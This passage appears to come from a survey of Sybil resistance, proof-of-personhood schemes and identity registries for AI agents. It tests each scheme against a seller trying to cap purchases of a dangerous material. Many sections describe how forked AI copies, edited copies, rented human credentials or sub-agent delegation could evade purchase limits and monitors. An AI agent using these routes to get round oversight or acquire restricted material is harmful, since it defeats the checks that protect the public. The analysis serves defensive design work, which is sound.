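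Stake, meaning money that a participant puts at risk, works better as a defense. If a system shares out rewards in proportion to stake, someone with 100 coins out of 1,000 gets a tenth. If they split those coins equally among five names, each name gets a fiftieth, and the total is still a tenth. Forking doesn't change this, because a mind that copies itself does not copy its coins. But stake does little to limit purchases of a dangerous material. If buyers could purchase in proportion to their stake, a rich one could openly buy 150 units under a single name. A fixed deposit per account would limit the number of accounts, provided the seller held all the deposits at the same time. With quick refunds, the same money could back one account after another, much as a slow computer can solve one puzzle after another.

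### Friends and registers

Social-graph methods rely on the fact that creating accounts is easy but getting strangers to befriend them is hard. A group of fake accounts will therefore have many links to each other and few to everyone else. SybilLimit, a well-known example, sends short random walks through the network from two accounts and records the link on which each walk ends. In a network with m links, if each account collects about √m of these final links, the two sets will overlap about 63 percent of the time when both accounts are in the same well-connected region. Refinements raise that figure to nearly 100 percent. If only a few links join the two accounts' regions, the sets rarely overlap.

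In *SoK*, a survey of these methods, Alvisi, Clement and colleagues (2013) tested what happens when the fake accounts do make friends with honest users. They joined an exact duplicate of a Facebook network to the original and varied the share of attempted links that honest users accepted. SybilLimit worked well at 1 percent, but its performance fell quickly at higher rates. Conductance, a measure of how narrow the network's worst bottleneck is, dropped from 0.020 to 0.005 when users accepted 1 percent of the links. At 10 percent it was back at 0.020, so it no longer revealed the join. Honest users also form tight communities with few links between them, so a method that looks for bottlenecks can mistake one of these communities for a Sybil attack.

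Cheap copying weakens this defence considerably, because making friends takes time and attention, and each copy has its own supply of both. A copy also remembers the original's friends and may have as good a claim to them as any other copy. Conitzer and Yokoo describe a rule that excludes accounts whose connections to trusted accounts all pass through the same k or fewer accounts, where k is the largest number of users who could plausibly conspire. Choosing k is hard when one user can fork into any number of copies with well-connected accounts.

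*Trust Without Trusting* (2026) adapts this approach to AI agents. Its protocol heavily penalises agents without endorsements from at least three unrelated fields, and it groups agents whose lists of endorsers overlap by 80 percent or more. Two agents that share nine endorsers and have one more each would be grouped, because nine of their eleven endorsers, or about 82 percent, are shared. Copies that spent a few months working for different clients would not be grouped. The protocol also attaches past violations to an agent's operator, so registering again does not clear them. This should work against copies too, as long as they have the same operator on record. The paper describes its thresholds as rules of thumb and leaves open how they behave under attack.

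Central registration is the one defence that Douceur's results do not rule out. For humans, an authority can check documents or fingerprints and issue one name per body. If minds can fork, the register can be accurate and still not help the monitor. Five copies that register after the fork are five different entities, and the authority would be right to list them separately. If the mind registered before the fork, all five may hold the same credential, and *AI Identity* notes that a valid credential does not prove that only one instance is using it. To help the monitor, the authority would need to record which minds descend from which, or keep the credential where a fork could not duplicate it.

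### Rules that make extra names useless

Economists have tried accepting that people will use several names and designing rules that are false-name-proof, meaning that no participant ever benefits from using more than one name.

Many ordinary rules fail this test. In one of Conitzer and Yokoo's examples, a seller auctions items A and B, and each winner pays the lowest bid that would still have won. Bob bids $100 for the pair. Alice values the pair at $80, so she loses if she bids under one name. If she uses two names and bids $80 for A under one and $80 for B under the other, she beats Bob. Each name could have bid $20 and still won, so Alice pays $40 in total for a pair that Bob valued more than she did. The seller can prevent this by always selling everything to a single bidder, but then someone who wants only A must buy B as well. The problem is worse in voting, where the best false-name-proof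 rule for two options flips a coin unless every vote agrees, so an option that leads 100 to 1 wins only half the time.

False-name-proof rules don't involve testing who is behind a name, so they work the same way whether the names belong to one process or to five copies that pool their gains. But they work badly as a limit on dangerous purchases. Suppose each customer's allowance depends only on how many names are in the market. For a second name to bring no extra material, two allowances after it arrives must not exceed one allowance before. Each new customer must therefore at least halve everyone's allowance. If a lone customer may buy 99 units, ten customers may buy at most about 0.19 units each, which would make the shop unworkable. Mazorra Roig and Della Penna use rules of this general kind, which they call "pie shrinking with crowding", for sharing out rewards. The seller could instead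 charge for each extra name, but a buyer who wants 150 units for a weapon may be willing to pay.

Checking only some of the names does not save much either. Conitzer and Yokoo report that it is enough to check two names in every group that might belong to one person who gained by splitting. This can save a lot in an auction, where few such groups exist. But if every customer buys 30 units, any four of them could be one buyer with 120. The seller can then leave at most two customers unchecked in the whole market, because every group of four must include two checked names. The method also depends on each person being able to produce identification for only one name, which is not true of copies that have each registered separately.

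Copies that do not pool their gains cause a different problem. Mazorra Roig and Della Penna found that some rules under which players gain nothing from false names lose that property when a player can commit its identities to act independently. Their examples include a standard model of competition between producers. Suppose two producers face a market where the price is 12 minus the total quantity sold, and production is free. Each sells 4 units at a price of 4 and earns 16. If one of them only trades under two names, it gains nothing. If it instead forks into two copies that each pursue their own profit, the market has three competitors, who each sell 3 units at a price of 3 and earn 9. The owner of the two copies then earns 18, 2 more than before the fork.

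### Copies as witnesses

Copies can also mislead a monitor by acting as witnesses, without buying anything. Five agents that vouch for a licence seem more convincing than one, but they may all be repeating the same observation. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, calls a report an epistemic Sybil if it adds no information about the fact in question beyond the reports already in hand. This means I(Θ; Z | R) = 0, where Θ is the fact, Z is the new report and R is the existing reports. The definition does not depend on who wrote the report or how original it sounds.

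Suppose a licence is as likely to be genuine as forged, and an agent that examines it is right 70 percent of the time. Two agents report that it is genuine. If the second agent only repeated the first's report, the probability that the licence is genuine is still 0.70. If they examined it independently, the probability is 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or about 0.845. The seller receives the same two reports in both cases, so whatever probability it chooses will be wrong by at least 0.072, half the difference, in one of them. Bara's theorem generalizes this result to any accuracy between 50 and 100 percent. So no rule that uses only the reports can both ignore every clone and give independent witnesses the weight they deserve.

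Forked copies often fall between these two cases. If each copy reads the same document, the copies can correct one another's reading mistakes, but not the errors in the document. In Bara's model, the combined precision of m such readings is 1/(σ² + ν²/m), where σ² is the error in the document and ν² is the error that each reader adds. Adding readers shrinks only ν²/m. When σ² and ν² are equal, 32 readings of one document are about as precise as 1.9 readings of separate documents. Readers that run on the same model also tend to make the same mistakes, which further limits the precision they can reach together.

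Bara tested this by having a small language model estimate the revenue of invented companies from short memos. Treating the reports as independent gave 95 percent ranges that contained the true figure 94 percent of the time with one report, but only 26 percent with 32 reports on the same memo. A method that accounted for the shared source stayed between 85 and 94 percent. When each of 16 reports came from its own memo, the two methods did equally well. The experiment used one model and one artificial task, so the exact figures may not carry over to other settings.

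Comparing the wording of the reports did not reveal where they came from. Bara tried a program that grouped similar explanations and counted each group as one source. Rewriting the explanations in different vocabulary, with the evidence unchanged, raised the program's average count by 1.4. Raising the true number of sources from one to four changed the count by 0.04, which is indistinguishable from zero.

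Provenance, an authenticated record of what each report derives from, can partly show whether reports are independent. If the record shows that a report was produced only from earlier ones, with no new information, the seller can ignore it. But two reports with separate recorded sources may still share an unrecorded cause, and copies of one model share whatever it learned in training. Agents that gain by appearing independent also have a reason to hide their ancestry. Bara suggests that agents might prove that their sources do not overlap without revealing them, but leaves open how to do this and how to keep the records accurate.

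## Proof of personhood and its limits for copyable minds

A central authority that wants to give each human one name needs proof of personhood, which is evidence that an account belongs to a human who holds no other account in the same system. The authority must therefore both tell humans from software and recognise anyone who has enrolled before.

*The economic security of Proof of Personhood services*, a technical note, proposes measuring a scheme by what an attacker must pay for each account after the first. Ideally the first account would be free and no amount of money would buy another. For the seller with a threshold of 100 units, the price of one extra account matters most, because a buyer who wants 150 units can avoid the flag by ordering under two names.

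### Four ways to count humans

World, an identity project that Sam Altman of OpenAI co-founded, tells people apart by their irises. *A Landscape Survey of Private Digital Credentials* (Larkin and DiResta, 2026) describes how World's Orb device scans a person's eyes and computes a code from them. World says it then deletes the image. To open an account at another service, the person sends a zero-knowledge proof that they enrolled, along with a one-time number called a nullifier, which is derived from their secret credential. The nullifier exposes a second use of the credential without naming its holder.

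A service that accepts this proof has to trust the Orb and the company behind it. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) notes that special-purpose hardware is hard for outsiders to check for backdoors, and that ordinary hardware may not detect a fake eye or fingerprint. World has published the Orb's design, but this does not prove that a particular Orb matches it. The operator of any such scheme could also issue credentials to people who do not exist.

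Government documents can be used without a new scan. Many passports contain a chip with data signed by the issuing state, and software can prove in zero knowledge that the signature is valid without revealing the holder's name. An issuer can record that a passport number has already been used to obtain a credential without recording which credential. This approach relies on states to give each person only one document and to issue none to fictitious people. It excludes the roughly 850 million people who, according to Adler and colleagues, have no official identification, and a hostile government could withhold documents from its critics.

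*Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) proposes a proof-of-personhood scheme for the European Union's digital identity wallets. A person shows official identity data once, to a single issuer, and receives a limited stock of tokens. The issuer signs the tokens without seeing them, so it cannot recognise them later. A website that receives a token learns only that some person vouches for the visitor. The scheme is meant to let each person appear as at most k visitors on a site in a given period. That limit will hold only once wallets restrict each person to one pseudonym at the issuer, which they do not yet do. Member states also guarantee uniqueness only within their own borders, so someone with identity data from two states could presumably get two stocks of tokens.

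The tokens are poorly suited to keeping a running total, because a seller cannot tell whether two visits came from the same person and so could add up purchases only within a visit. If k were 3, the seller would have to stop each visit at 33 units to keep a person below 100. Porcelli's preferred future design replaces the tokens with a pseudonym for each site, which would let the seller total a person's purchases across visits.

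Social vouching relies on other people's knowledge of the applicant. Proof of Humanity publishes a photo and video of each applicant and requires an existing member to vouch for them. BrightID verifies users through either a video call with a trusted host or a score based on how closely they are connected to people the network already accepts. AI-generated video threatens any check done on a screen. Even honest vouching is better evidence that a person exists than that they haven't enrolled before. Adler and colleagues note that someone with separate circles of friends may collect a credential from each.

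The remaining approach uses the fact that nobody can be in two places at once. Bryan Ford proposed "pseudonym parties", which he discusses in *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* (2020). People enter an enclosed area before a deadline, the organisers shut the doors, and each person gets one credential on the way out. If every town holds its party at the same time, nobody can attend two. Participants don't have to give a name, but they have to trust the organisers of every other party not to hand out extra credentials. They also have to attend in person, which is hard for anyone who is ill or at work.

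Idena, a blockchain project, moved the gathering online. According to CoinDesk, members met periodically to solve puzzles that required common sense, which computers were thought to lack. Any such test will eventually stop working as AI improves. *Human Challenge Oracle* (2026) rates the AI resistance of personhood schemes as "High (initially)" and proposes replacing one-time checks with repeated, timed tasks. Maintaining an account would then take more work, but the scheme would still need tasks that humans do better than AI under time pressure. Porcelli cites work in which an adaptive program recovered within months from each new defence against automated visitors.

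### Real humans, rented accounts

World is the largest of these schemes. It reported nearly 38 million users at the end of 2025, of whom 17,827,388 had verified. Proof of Humanity has just over 20,000 registrations, according to Larkin and DiResta. Gitcoin, the largest application that uses BrightID, had 32,447 verified BrightID users in February 2026. Idena had several thousand members in the spring of 2022. Even World has verified only about 0.2 percent of humanity, so a seller that required its credential would turn away nearly everyone.

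A system can also have far more accounts than verified people. Humanity Protocol, which scans palms, claimed more than eight million human IDs. In leaked audio from June 2025, its founder, Terence Kwok, said users had created nine million IDs, many were bots, and the number of verified people was approaching one million. He later told DL News that not every ID had completed verification.

Idena's history shows that a scheme can verify humans correctly and still fail to count independent ones. *Compressed to 0* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) follows it from its launch in August 2019 to a crisis in May 2022. Hidden pools of accounts soon appeared. Some were cooperative, but "puppeteers" controlled most of them. At best, a puppeteer paid people to keep proving they were unique humans and took their secret keys in return. A human passed each test, as intended, but a single puppeteer controlled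 many of the resulting accounts. Idena responded by experimenting with rewards based on how much money members staked.

People have long sold this kind of help. By 2010, according to Porcelli, a market was reselling human labour to solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots, for as little as one dollar per thousand. Adler and colleagues cite an estimate that the underground trade in registering accounts was worth 4.8 to 128.1 million dollars a year as of 2022. Renting a personhood credential should cost more than buying a solved CAPTCHA, because each person has only one. But people who have no other use for theirs may rent it out cheaply, and World attracted users partly by giving them free digital tokens. The Defiant's *World Enters 'Phase 3'* reports that World is now winding down token-based growth and turning to paid verification.

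*Scarcity Is Not Enough* (2026), an analysis of what makes Sybil attacks costly, treats World ID as one channel per verified human, but only to the extent that nobody can resell or share the credential and no automated agent can generate one. Idena did not meet that condition, and periodic checks would not have solved the problem, because the puppeteers paid people to pass them.

Biometric schemes also depend on regulators. By April 2026 Colombia had ordered the "immediate and permanent closure" of World's operation there for breaking data protection law. Larkin and DiResta also name Thailand, Kenya and the Philippines among countries that have disputed World's claim to delete biometric data or prohibited its rollout. These orders concern privacy and are not evidence that World counted anyone twice, but they mean that a seller relying on one biometric provider may find a whole country's customers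 unable to enrol.

### Personhood credentials

Adler and colleagues, a group of more than thirty from companies, universities and non-profits, describe what a good scheme should achieve without choosing a method. A personhood credential is an anonymous credential, a signed statement that the holder can prove facts about without showing it. The holder can prove that an issuer believes they are a real person who has not received a credential from it before.

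One proposal for personhood credentials sets two requirements. The first is a credential limit, under which each issuer gives each person at most one credential. The issuer checks for duplicates at enrolment, and the credential either expires or requires the holder to prove periodically that it is still theirs. The second is unlinkable pseudonymity, which lets the holder use a different pseudonym at each service. Nobody can link these pseudonyms through the credential, even if the services and the issuer pool their records.

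A person might enrol by presenting a passport or a tax number, which at some stage required them to appear in person. The issuer records that the document has been used and issues the credential. When the person later opens an account with a seller, their device uses the credential's secret to compute a pseudonym specific to that seller and proves in zero knowledge that the credential is valid. If the seller closes the account for abuse, the person cannot open another with the same credential. The seller can also add up everything the person buys there without learning who they are.

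Adler and colleagues want several issuers of personhood credentials, so that no institution gains too much power over who can take part online. However, if a seller allows 30 units per credential and accepts five issuers, one human can honestly hold five credentials and buy 150 units. The seller could accept only one issuer, but its customers would then depend on that issuer's goodwill.

The other gap comes from the privacy guarantee. Porcelli gives the example of Alice, who reads three websites. Each site counts her once, so together they count three visitors, and nobody can correct the sum. Likewise, someone could buy 75 units from each of two sellers, and neither seller would know the total was 150. The sellers could close this gap by acting as a single service, with one pseudonym per buyer, but each could then see a buyer's activity at the other.

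Adler and colleagues warn that people without a credential may lose access to services or find that others dismiss what they say. Those with one may speak less freely if they suspect, even wrongly, that someone can trace them. Issuers could forge credentials for their own use, and dishonest services could trick people into uploading identity documents by pretending to check a credential. Adler and colleagues also expect "authentication farms", where people verify accounts and hand them over to AI, if a service doesn't limit how often someone can use a credential.

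An issuer that keeps no information about its users protects their privacy, but it cannot tell which credential to cancel when someone loses one. If it issues a replacement on request, a person can keep the old credential and have two. Short expiry dates reduce this problem but do not eliminate it.

*A Cryptographic Framework for Proof of Personhood* (Choudhuri, Garg and colleagues, 2026) formally defines these ideas and adds a second type of credential. Trusted authorities issue personhood credentials, which attest that a holder is unique and may include basic facts such as age. People issue the second type, verifiable relationship credentials, to one another to record reputation and real-world dealings, such as having worked together. A holder can combine both types in one zero-knowledge proof.

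Choudhuri and colleagues define Sybil resistance, authenticated personhood and unlinkability across contexts using "ideal functionalities", a standard method in cryptography. An ideal functionality is an imaginary, perfectly honest party that does the whole job. A real protocol counts as secure if an attacker can do no more against it than against this imaginary party. Choudhuri and colleagues also give constructions that satisfy their definitions.

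Such proofs are valuable because an informal design can leak a link between two pseudonyms without anyone noticing. But they don't cover enrolment, so they can't show that an official checked the passport properly. Nor can they show that the holder hasn't rented out the key. LF Decentralized Trust's *Proof of Personhood in Action*, which describes a demonstration using the same two credential types, says that companies, universities or communities would confirm that a person is unique within their own "ecosystem". Someone who belongs to three ecosystems could therefore be confirmed as unique three times, once in each.

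### Why the schemes do not carry over to copies

Adler and colleagues rely on AI being unable to pass for a person offline or break strong cryptography. These limits may keep a digital mind from enrolling as a human, but they do not help an issuer give each digital mind only one credential. Adler and colleagues describe a biometric as a measurement of something persistent and unique to a person. A digital mind's memories and values are neither persistent nor unique, because learning changes them and forking duplicates them.

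| Basis of the scheme | Why it works for humans | What happens when a mind forks into five |
|---|---|---|
| Biometrics | Each person has one body to measure | There is no body, and any stored pattern is copied |
| Documents | A state registers each birth once | Five copies claim one registration |
| Vouching | Friends know the applicant as one person | Friends recognise all five copies |
| Simultaneous tests | A person can attend only one at a time | Each copy attends a different one |

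Copying a credential does less harm than copying a mind and then enrolling each copy. Suppose a mind enrolls once and then forks into five copies that all inherit the same secret. Each copy would produce the same pseudonym at a given seller, so the seller's purchase limit would apply to their combined total. The limit fails if each copy can obtain its own credential.

Five copies of an enrolled mind could each try to renew its credential. Each would tell the issuer, truthfully as far as it knew, that it was the mind that enrolled last year. Adler and colleagues suggest back-up codes, security questions and hardware tokens for recovering a lost credential, but all five copies would know the codes and the answers. A hardware token is a physical object, so it isn't duplicated when the mind is copied. However, it only identifies whichever copy has access to it, and that copy may have no better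 claim than the others.

Emulated brains would cause problems even in a proof-of-personhood scheme limited to humans. If a woman enrolled and someone later emulated her brain, the emulation would remember her codes. The two might compete for one credential while she was alive, and the emulation could keep using it after her death until the issuer next required an in-person check.

### Humans who vouch for agents

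The substitute now in use is to count the humans responsible for the minds instead of the minds themselves. Reid and colleagues recommend at most one root credential per human principal, with every agent bound to a principal so that others can see when several agents belong to the same one. Adler and colleagues proposed something similar in 2024, giving the example of a buyer who sends several agents to make low offers at an auction, hoping to convince the seller that the item is worth little. To avoid being misled, the seller would only need to know that the agents share a principal.

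World launched a product of this kind, AgentKit, in March 2026. Snow (2026), in *Sam Altman's human verification company is now building for AI agents*, describes it as a toolkit that lets verified humans delegate their identity to AI agents. According to Browserbase, a company that runs web browsers for AI agents, someone who has passed the Orb's scan registers an agent by linking its digital wallet to their own verified status in AgentBook, a public register on World's blockchain. They do this once per wallet.

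Exa's *What is AgentKit?* describes the next step at Exa, a search engine for AI agents. An agent without an account gets a challenge, which it signs with its wallet. Exa checks the signature, looks up the wallet in AgentBook and gets back an anonymous ID for the human behind it. If that human has free searches left, the agent can use one. Otherwise it must pay.

This works well for the five copies if one person sponsors them all. The seller adds up purchases by human ID, so it does not matter how many wallets the copies use, where they run, or whether the seller knows that a fork took place. Purchases by the sponsor's unrelated agents would count toward the same total, which is reasonable if they all buy for the same person.

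World demonstrated its one-per-person limit by offering 500 hats to verified humans. Unchained's *World expands AgentKit* reports that buyers in four countries claimed all 500, using agents that found the shop, applied a discount and completed the orders. It also reports that creating extra agents brought no extra hats. This shows that the limit works among people who have little reason to cheat, since hardly anyone would rent a stranger's identity to get a hat.

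A World Foundation engineer told DefiLlama that payment alone cannot share out scarce goods fairly, because agents that can pay on their own can buy up all the tickets to an event. A limit per human addresses this, but it may reveal more about a person than a personhood credential would. If AgentBook gives every service the same ID for the same human, as a public register suggests, services could combine their records. Two sellers could then notice that the same person's agents had bought 75 units from each of them, but anyone else could also follow that person's agents across services.

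*Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026), a work of speculative design, imagines a technical standard that requires every agent to have a human owner, which excludes any mind without one. It also asks what happens when the owner dies. The owner can name an heir, but unless the system can tell who is human, an agent could name another agent, or a new wallet of its own, as heir. Someone also has to be able to declare the owner dead. On an open blockchain, adopting the standard is voluntary, and "feral" agents would not adopt it.

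Regular re-authentication would settle some of this, because a dead sponsor cannot return to the Orb. The agent would lose its access at the next check, however well it had behaved. That is tolerable for today's shopping assistants, but it would be much harsher for an emulated brain that had supported itself for twenty years and whose last human friend had just died.

Sponsors can also lend their allowances. The three checks that Exa describes show that a verified human once registered the wallet and has free uses left, but not that this human still controls the agent or knows what it is doing. Someone could register a wallet, sell its key and forget about it. Porcelli lists this "renter" among the adversaries a personhood scheme must face, and Idena's puppeteers did much the same with human accounts.

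A buyer would need only a small share of humans to rent out their allowances. If one in a thousand of World's verified users did so, the buyer could collect about 17,800 allowances and use 99 units of each, acquiring more than 1.7 million units without triggering a flag. Adler and colleagues expect the threat of suspension to discipline sponsors, but a suspension applies only at one service, under that service's pseudonym. People who never intended to buy the restricted material lose nothing when its seller bans them, and they are the most likely to rent out their allowances there. A penalty that applied across all services would deter more sponsors, but it would require linking their pseudonyms.

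### When an edited copy counts as a new mind

With a limit per human, nobody needs to decide when a mind is new. An issuer that enrolled digital minds directly would have to decide this at every application, and applicants could edit themselves to get the answer they wanted.

Technical definitions of an agent offer little help. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI agents on blockchains, defines an agent by its unique identifier, keys, declared capabilities, model and degree of autonomy. An exact copy that opens a new blockchain account has a new identifier, so it counts as another agent. That is sensible for keeping records, but a copy can get the new identifier for only about 18 times the cost of a simple transfer.

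An issuer could compute a digital fingerprint of each mind's weights and memories and refuse a credential to any mind whose fingerprint it had already seen. This would stop exact copies from getting credentials of their own, but a copy that changed one number in its weights, or remembered one more sentence, would have a different fingerprint and could claim a new credential.

A test of similarity would sometimes count copies as different minds and unrelated minds as the same one. Suppose the issuer describes each mind by 15 yes-or-no traits and counts two minds as different if at least 7 traits differ. Coding theory, the mathematics of error-correcting codes, shows that 32 such descriptions can each differ from all the others by at least 7 traits. A mind could therefore make 32 copies with the same goals but different languages, manners and tastes in music, and collect 32 credentials. Two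 unrelated minds with random traits would count as the same mind about 30 percent of the time, so in a register with thousands of entries, an honest newcomer would almost certainly be mistaken for someone already registered.

Comparing more traits would help honest newcomers, but it would also give a dishonest mind more to edit. Iris codes do not have this problem because people cannot change their iris patterns before each scan. Comparing goals would work better if the issuer could read them reliably.

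A copy's ancestry is harder to change than its character. If the issuer refused a credential to any mind with an enrolled ancestor, altering a copy would not help it get another credential. However, the issuer would need trustworthy records of every fork, and a new mind trained from scratch on an old one's writings might share its aims without descending from it in the usual sense. The rule would also limit copies that separated long ago to one credential between them, unless their lineage had some way to divide what it shared.

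In the terms of the note on economic security, a scheme's strength depends on how hard it is to get a second credential. Under a human scheme, the buyer has to find another person and pay them. Under a careless scheme for digital minds, a second credential takes a few seconds of editing, and each one after that takes the same effort.

### Digital minds that are persons

Some digital minds might be persons in the moral sense, with interests of their own. A credential that only humans can hold would then exclude beings who have as good a claim to take part as anyone else. This objection is most serious for emulated brains. A man who became software could lose his bank account, his vote and his personhood credential, even though his memories and character were intact.

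Adler and colleagues anticipate part of this. They use "person" to mean a human being and add that this implies no view on whether future AI systems could be moral persons or deserve legal personhood. They designed the credential to limit large-scale deception, which it can do because human bodies are scarce. On this reply, refusing the credential to a digital mind is not a judgment of its worth.

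The reply is convincing while the credential is one option among several, but much weaker once services require it for everything. Ford's paper treats personhood as the basis of "inalienable digital participation rights". If a credential carries such rights, whoever decides who can hold it is not only controlling fraud but also deciding who belongs to the public. But giving one to every copy would let a single mind outvote a city by forking. A digital person therefore has a claim to some voice, but it is not obvious that each of its copies has a claim to a separate one.

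Selling materials is easier than counting votes, because a seller can offer different terms to different customers. Exa lets agents without a human sponsor pay for searches, and Porcelli's websites may choose which declared machines to admit. The seller in the example could limit all unsponsored minds to a shared total of 99 units. They couldn't get more by forking or editing themselves, but the first few to arrive could use up the whole amount.

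## Identity systems for AI agents

A seller that counts purchases by human sponsor can tell which ones belong to the same person, but not which of that person's agents made them. If one agent malfunctions, the seller has to block all of them or none. Agent identity systems give each agent its own name. Their designers mostly focus on everyday problems, such as deciding what an agent may access and whom to contact when it goes wrong, but some also say what should happen to the name when an agent copies itself.

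### What an agent ID carries

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines an ID as a container for an identifier and attributes. The identifier is a unique string that identifies one instance, roughly one user's chat session. The attributes are any facts about that instance that others might need. Similarly, a tail number identifies one particular Boeing 747 and can be used to look up that plane's maintenance record and facts about all 747s. Naming only the model would not be enough, because two sessions with the same model can behave very differently, for example if an attacker has hijacked one of them.

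The most useful attributes for a monitor are the IDs of the instance that created an agent and of any instances the agent has created. In one of the paper's scenarios, a user tells an agent to run a phone scam, and the agent creates sub-agents at several companies to make the calls. Each sub-agent shows the telephone service an ID that links to the original agent's, so the police can trace any call back to the user. Chan and colleagues concede that tracing internet addresses might also identify the user, but more slowly.

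Existing tools are bad at attributing actions to one agent. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) points out that agents now log in with tokens that each work at only one service. These tokens can't link an agent's acts at two services, or a sub-agent's acts to the agent that made it. The paper describes two things an ID could contain. Identity binding checks who a person or company is and links them to the agent, much as a vehicle registry links a number plate to a driver. Certification is a claim by a developer or auditor about the agent, such as which tools it can use. A certificate is only as reliable as the certifier's checks. TRUSTe, a firm that certified websites' privacy policies, often made no checks, and one study found that sites with its certificate were less trustworthy than sites without it.

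The 2024 paper also deals with some forks directly. If a user asks a chatbot for a second version of a reply and then continues from both versions, the conversation splits into two branches. Chan and colleagues would give each branch its own ID, linked to its ancestor. This suits monitoring because a seller could hold each branch responsible for its own purchases and still total the purchases across branches.

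The links between IDs are easy to lose, though. Chan and colleagues tentatively suggest that a saved conversation should keep its ID when the user reloads it. Reloading the same conversation twice could then create two copies with one ID, while branching it would create two linked IDs, even though much the same thing had happened to the agent. A user could also paste the old conversation into a new chat and get a fresh ID with no link. The provider could look for this by comparing the contents of each user's chats, but Chan and colleagues think such an invasive measure may be appropriate only when the stakes are high.

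### One purchase, step by step

An ID identifies an agent, but a seller also needs to know whether anyone authorised the agent's purchase. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro et al., 2025) proposes authenticated delegation, which lets outsiders verify that they are dealing with an AI agent, that it acts for a specific human, and that this human gave it the permissions it is using. The proposal extends OAuth and OpenID Connect, the protocols that let people log in to one site with an account from another, or let an app read their calendar.

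Suppose Ruth, a laboratory manager, wants her agent to buy 30 units of the restricted material. Ruth has a signed digital ID from an identity provider that knows her. The agent has its own secret key and a signed digital ID from the company that runs it. Ruth delegates the purchase by signing a credential that names the agent and allows it to buy up to 30 units from this seller before Friday. The agent attaches the credential to its order and signs the order with its key.

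The seller verifies Ruth's signature on the credential and the agent's signature on the order. It also checks that the quantity and date are within the limits Ruth set. If Ruth later stops trusting the agent, she revokes the credential, and any seller that checks for revoked credentials will refuse the agent's next order.

The chain gets longer if Ruth's agent hands the job to a sub-agent. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension of that login protocol, would require systems to check every link and would forbid agents from passing on more permission than they hold. This rule would not limit how much the sub-agents could buy in total. An agent with permission to buy 30 units could pass that permission to each of five sub-agents without breaking the rule, and together they could buy 150. To prevent this, the seller has to count all five orders against Ruth's original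 credential, or someone has to divide the allowance among the sub-agents.

Revocation also takes time, and an agent can act in the interval. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* describes a case where an owner suspects tampering and revokes a trading agent's authority while the agent has a $50,000 trade pending on a blockchain. The proposed design holds large trades for 64 blocks, or about 13 minutes, and a revocation takes about 20 blocks to become final. Revoking five blocks after the agent submits the trade will stop it, but waiting more than about nine minutes may be too late.

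### Registries old and new

Syros, Suri and colleagues (2025) built and tested *SAGA*, a system with a central registry called the Provider. Once an outside service has confirmed that a user is human, the user registers with the Provider and then registers each agent. The Provider stores the agent's name, device, network address and public keys, and a contact policy in which the user lists who may contact the agent. When agent B tries to contact agent A, the Provider checks A's policy and, if the policy allows contact, gives B a one-time key. B presents the key to A and receives a token that is valid for a limited time and number of requests. The two agents then communicate directly. With the agents and the Provider on three continents, Syros and colleagues reported an added delay of 0.165 seconds for tasks that took 28 seconds or more.

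The framework in *Who is the 'I' in AI?* needs no central registrar. An agent generates a key pair, derives its identifier from the public key and records it on a blockchain. The record also contains a hash of the model's weights (a short fingerprint that changes if the weights do) and the identifier of the human owner, who signs to confirm the link. ERC-8004, a standard proposed in 2025 for the Ethereum blockchain, has fewer requirements. It gives each agent a transferable token that points to a file describing the agent, and sets up separate registries for feedback about agents and for checks on their work.

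Standards bodies have mostly started from the way companies already identify software in data centres. *AI Identity* reports that, in April 2026, the main approach treated an agent as a "workload" and gave it a certificate naming an organisation's domain and a path within it. An early draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets internet standards, added credentials that bind the agent to a human or corporate owner. The OpenID Foundation was working on ways for an agent to act on a user's behalf, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had a project on agent identity at its cybersecurity centre. No standard format existed for a chain of delegation. In August 2026, Reid and colleagues still counted agent identity standards among the gaps in the infrastructure that other controls depend on.

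| Design | Who registers the agent | What the name attaches to | Who can link its actions | If a copy registers again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDs from an AI provider | The company that runs the agent | One instance | That company, and services that compare IDs | New name with a link to the ancestor, unless the user hides the fork |
| SAGA | A verified human | A user, a device and a set of keys | The Provider, and agents that compare notes | New name under whichever human registers it |
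| Decentralised framework | Anyone who pays the fee | A key, a model and a human owner | Anyone who reads the blockchain | New name with the same model hash |
| ERC-8004 | Anyone who pays the fee | A blockchain token | Anyone who reads the blockchain | New name |
| Workload certificates | The organisation that runs the software | A place in that organisation's systems | That organisation | Depends on the organisation's own rules |

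### When the agent forks

In all of these designs, a copy that takes its parent's key makes two actors look like one. This is often harmless for a running total, since both actors' purchases land on the same account, but it makes it harder to tell which of them is to blame for an action. If the copy registers under a new name instead, it is easier to tell which actor is to blame, but one source looks like two and its purchases are split across accounts, so neither account shows the full total.

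SAGA considers an attacker who tells an agent to copy itself, on the same device or someone else's, and to give the copy its keys and any remaining tokens. The Provider won't register the copy, because only users can register agents. The copy therefore has only its parent's identity and can reach only the agents its parent could.

The parent and its copies also share the parent's limits. The Provider counts how many one-time keys it has given out under each name. If a contact policy allows 15 keys and each token allows 10 requests, the parent and its copies can make 150 requests in total, however many copies there are. Purchases by the five copies would likewise count toward one total.

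If all copies of an agent share its name and signature, a monitor has close to what it needs to add up their risk. But if one copy commits fraud, its signature will be indistinguishable from its parent's, and blocking the name will also stop the copies that did nothing wrong.

SAGA's protection depends on the check that keeps agents from registering as users. Syros and colleagues tested eight attacks, including one in which an agent tries to register copies of itself, and the Provider rejected it because it could not pass as human. But they assumed that attackers can't get past that check, so the test shows that the check is in the right place but gives little evidence of whether a capable AI could pass it.

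A human can help without defeating the check. Ruth, for example, could register the five copies herself as five agents with different names. Each name would include her user identifier, which in SAGA is an email address, so an alert seller could still group them. If five people each registered one copy, the seller could not group them this way. Syros and colleagues say that SAGA prevents Sybil attacks because every agent must have a unique identity, but this requirement only stops two registered agents from having the same name, so one actor can still have several names.

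*Who is the 'I' in AI?* is more explicit about this limit. It proves a theorem on "Sybil and impersonation resistance", but a remark explains that the theorem covers only an attacker posing as an already registered agent. The framework relies on blockchain fees to discourage people from creating identities in bulk. Xia and colleagues' figure of about 18 simple transfers per identifier suggests that five identifiers would not cost a serious buyer much.

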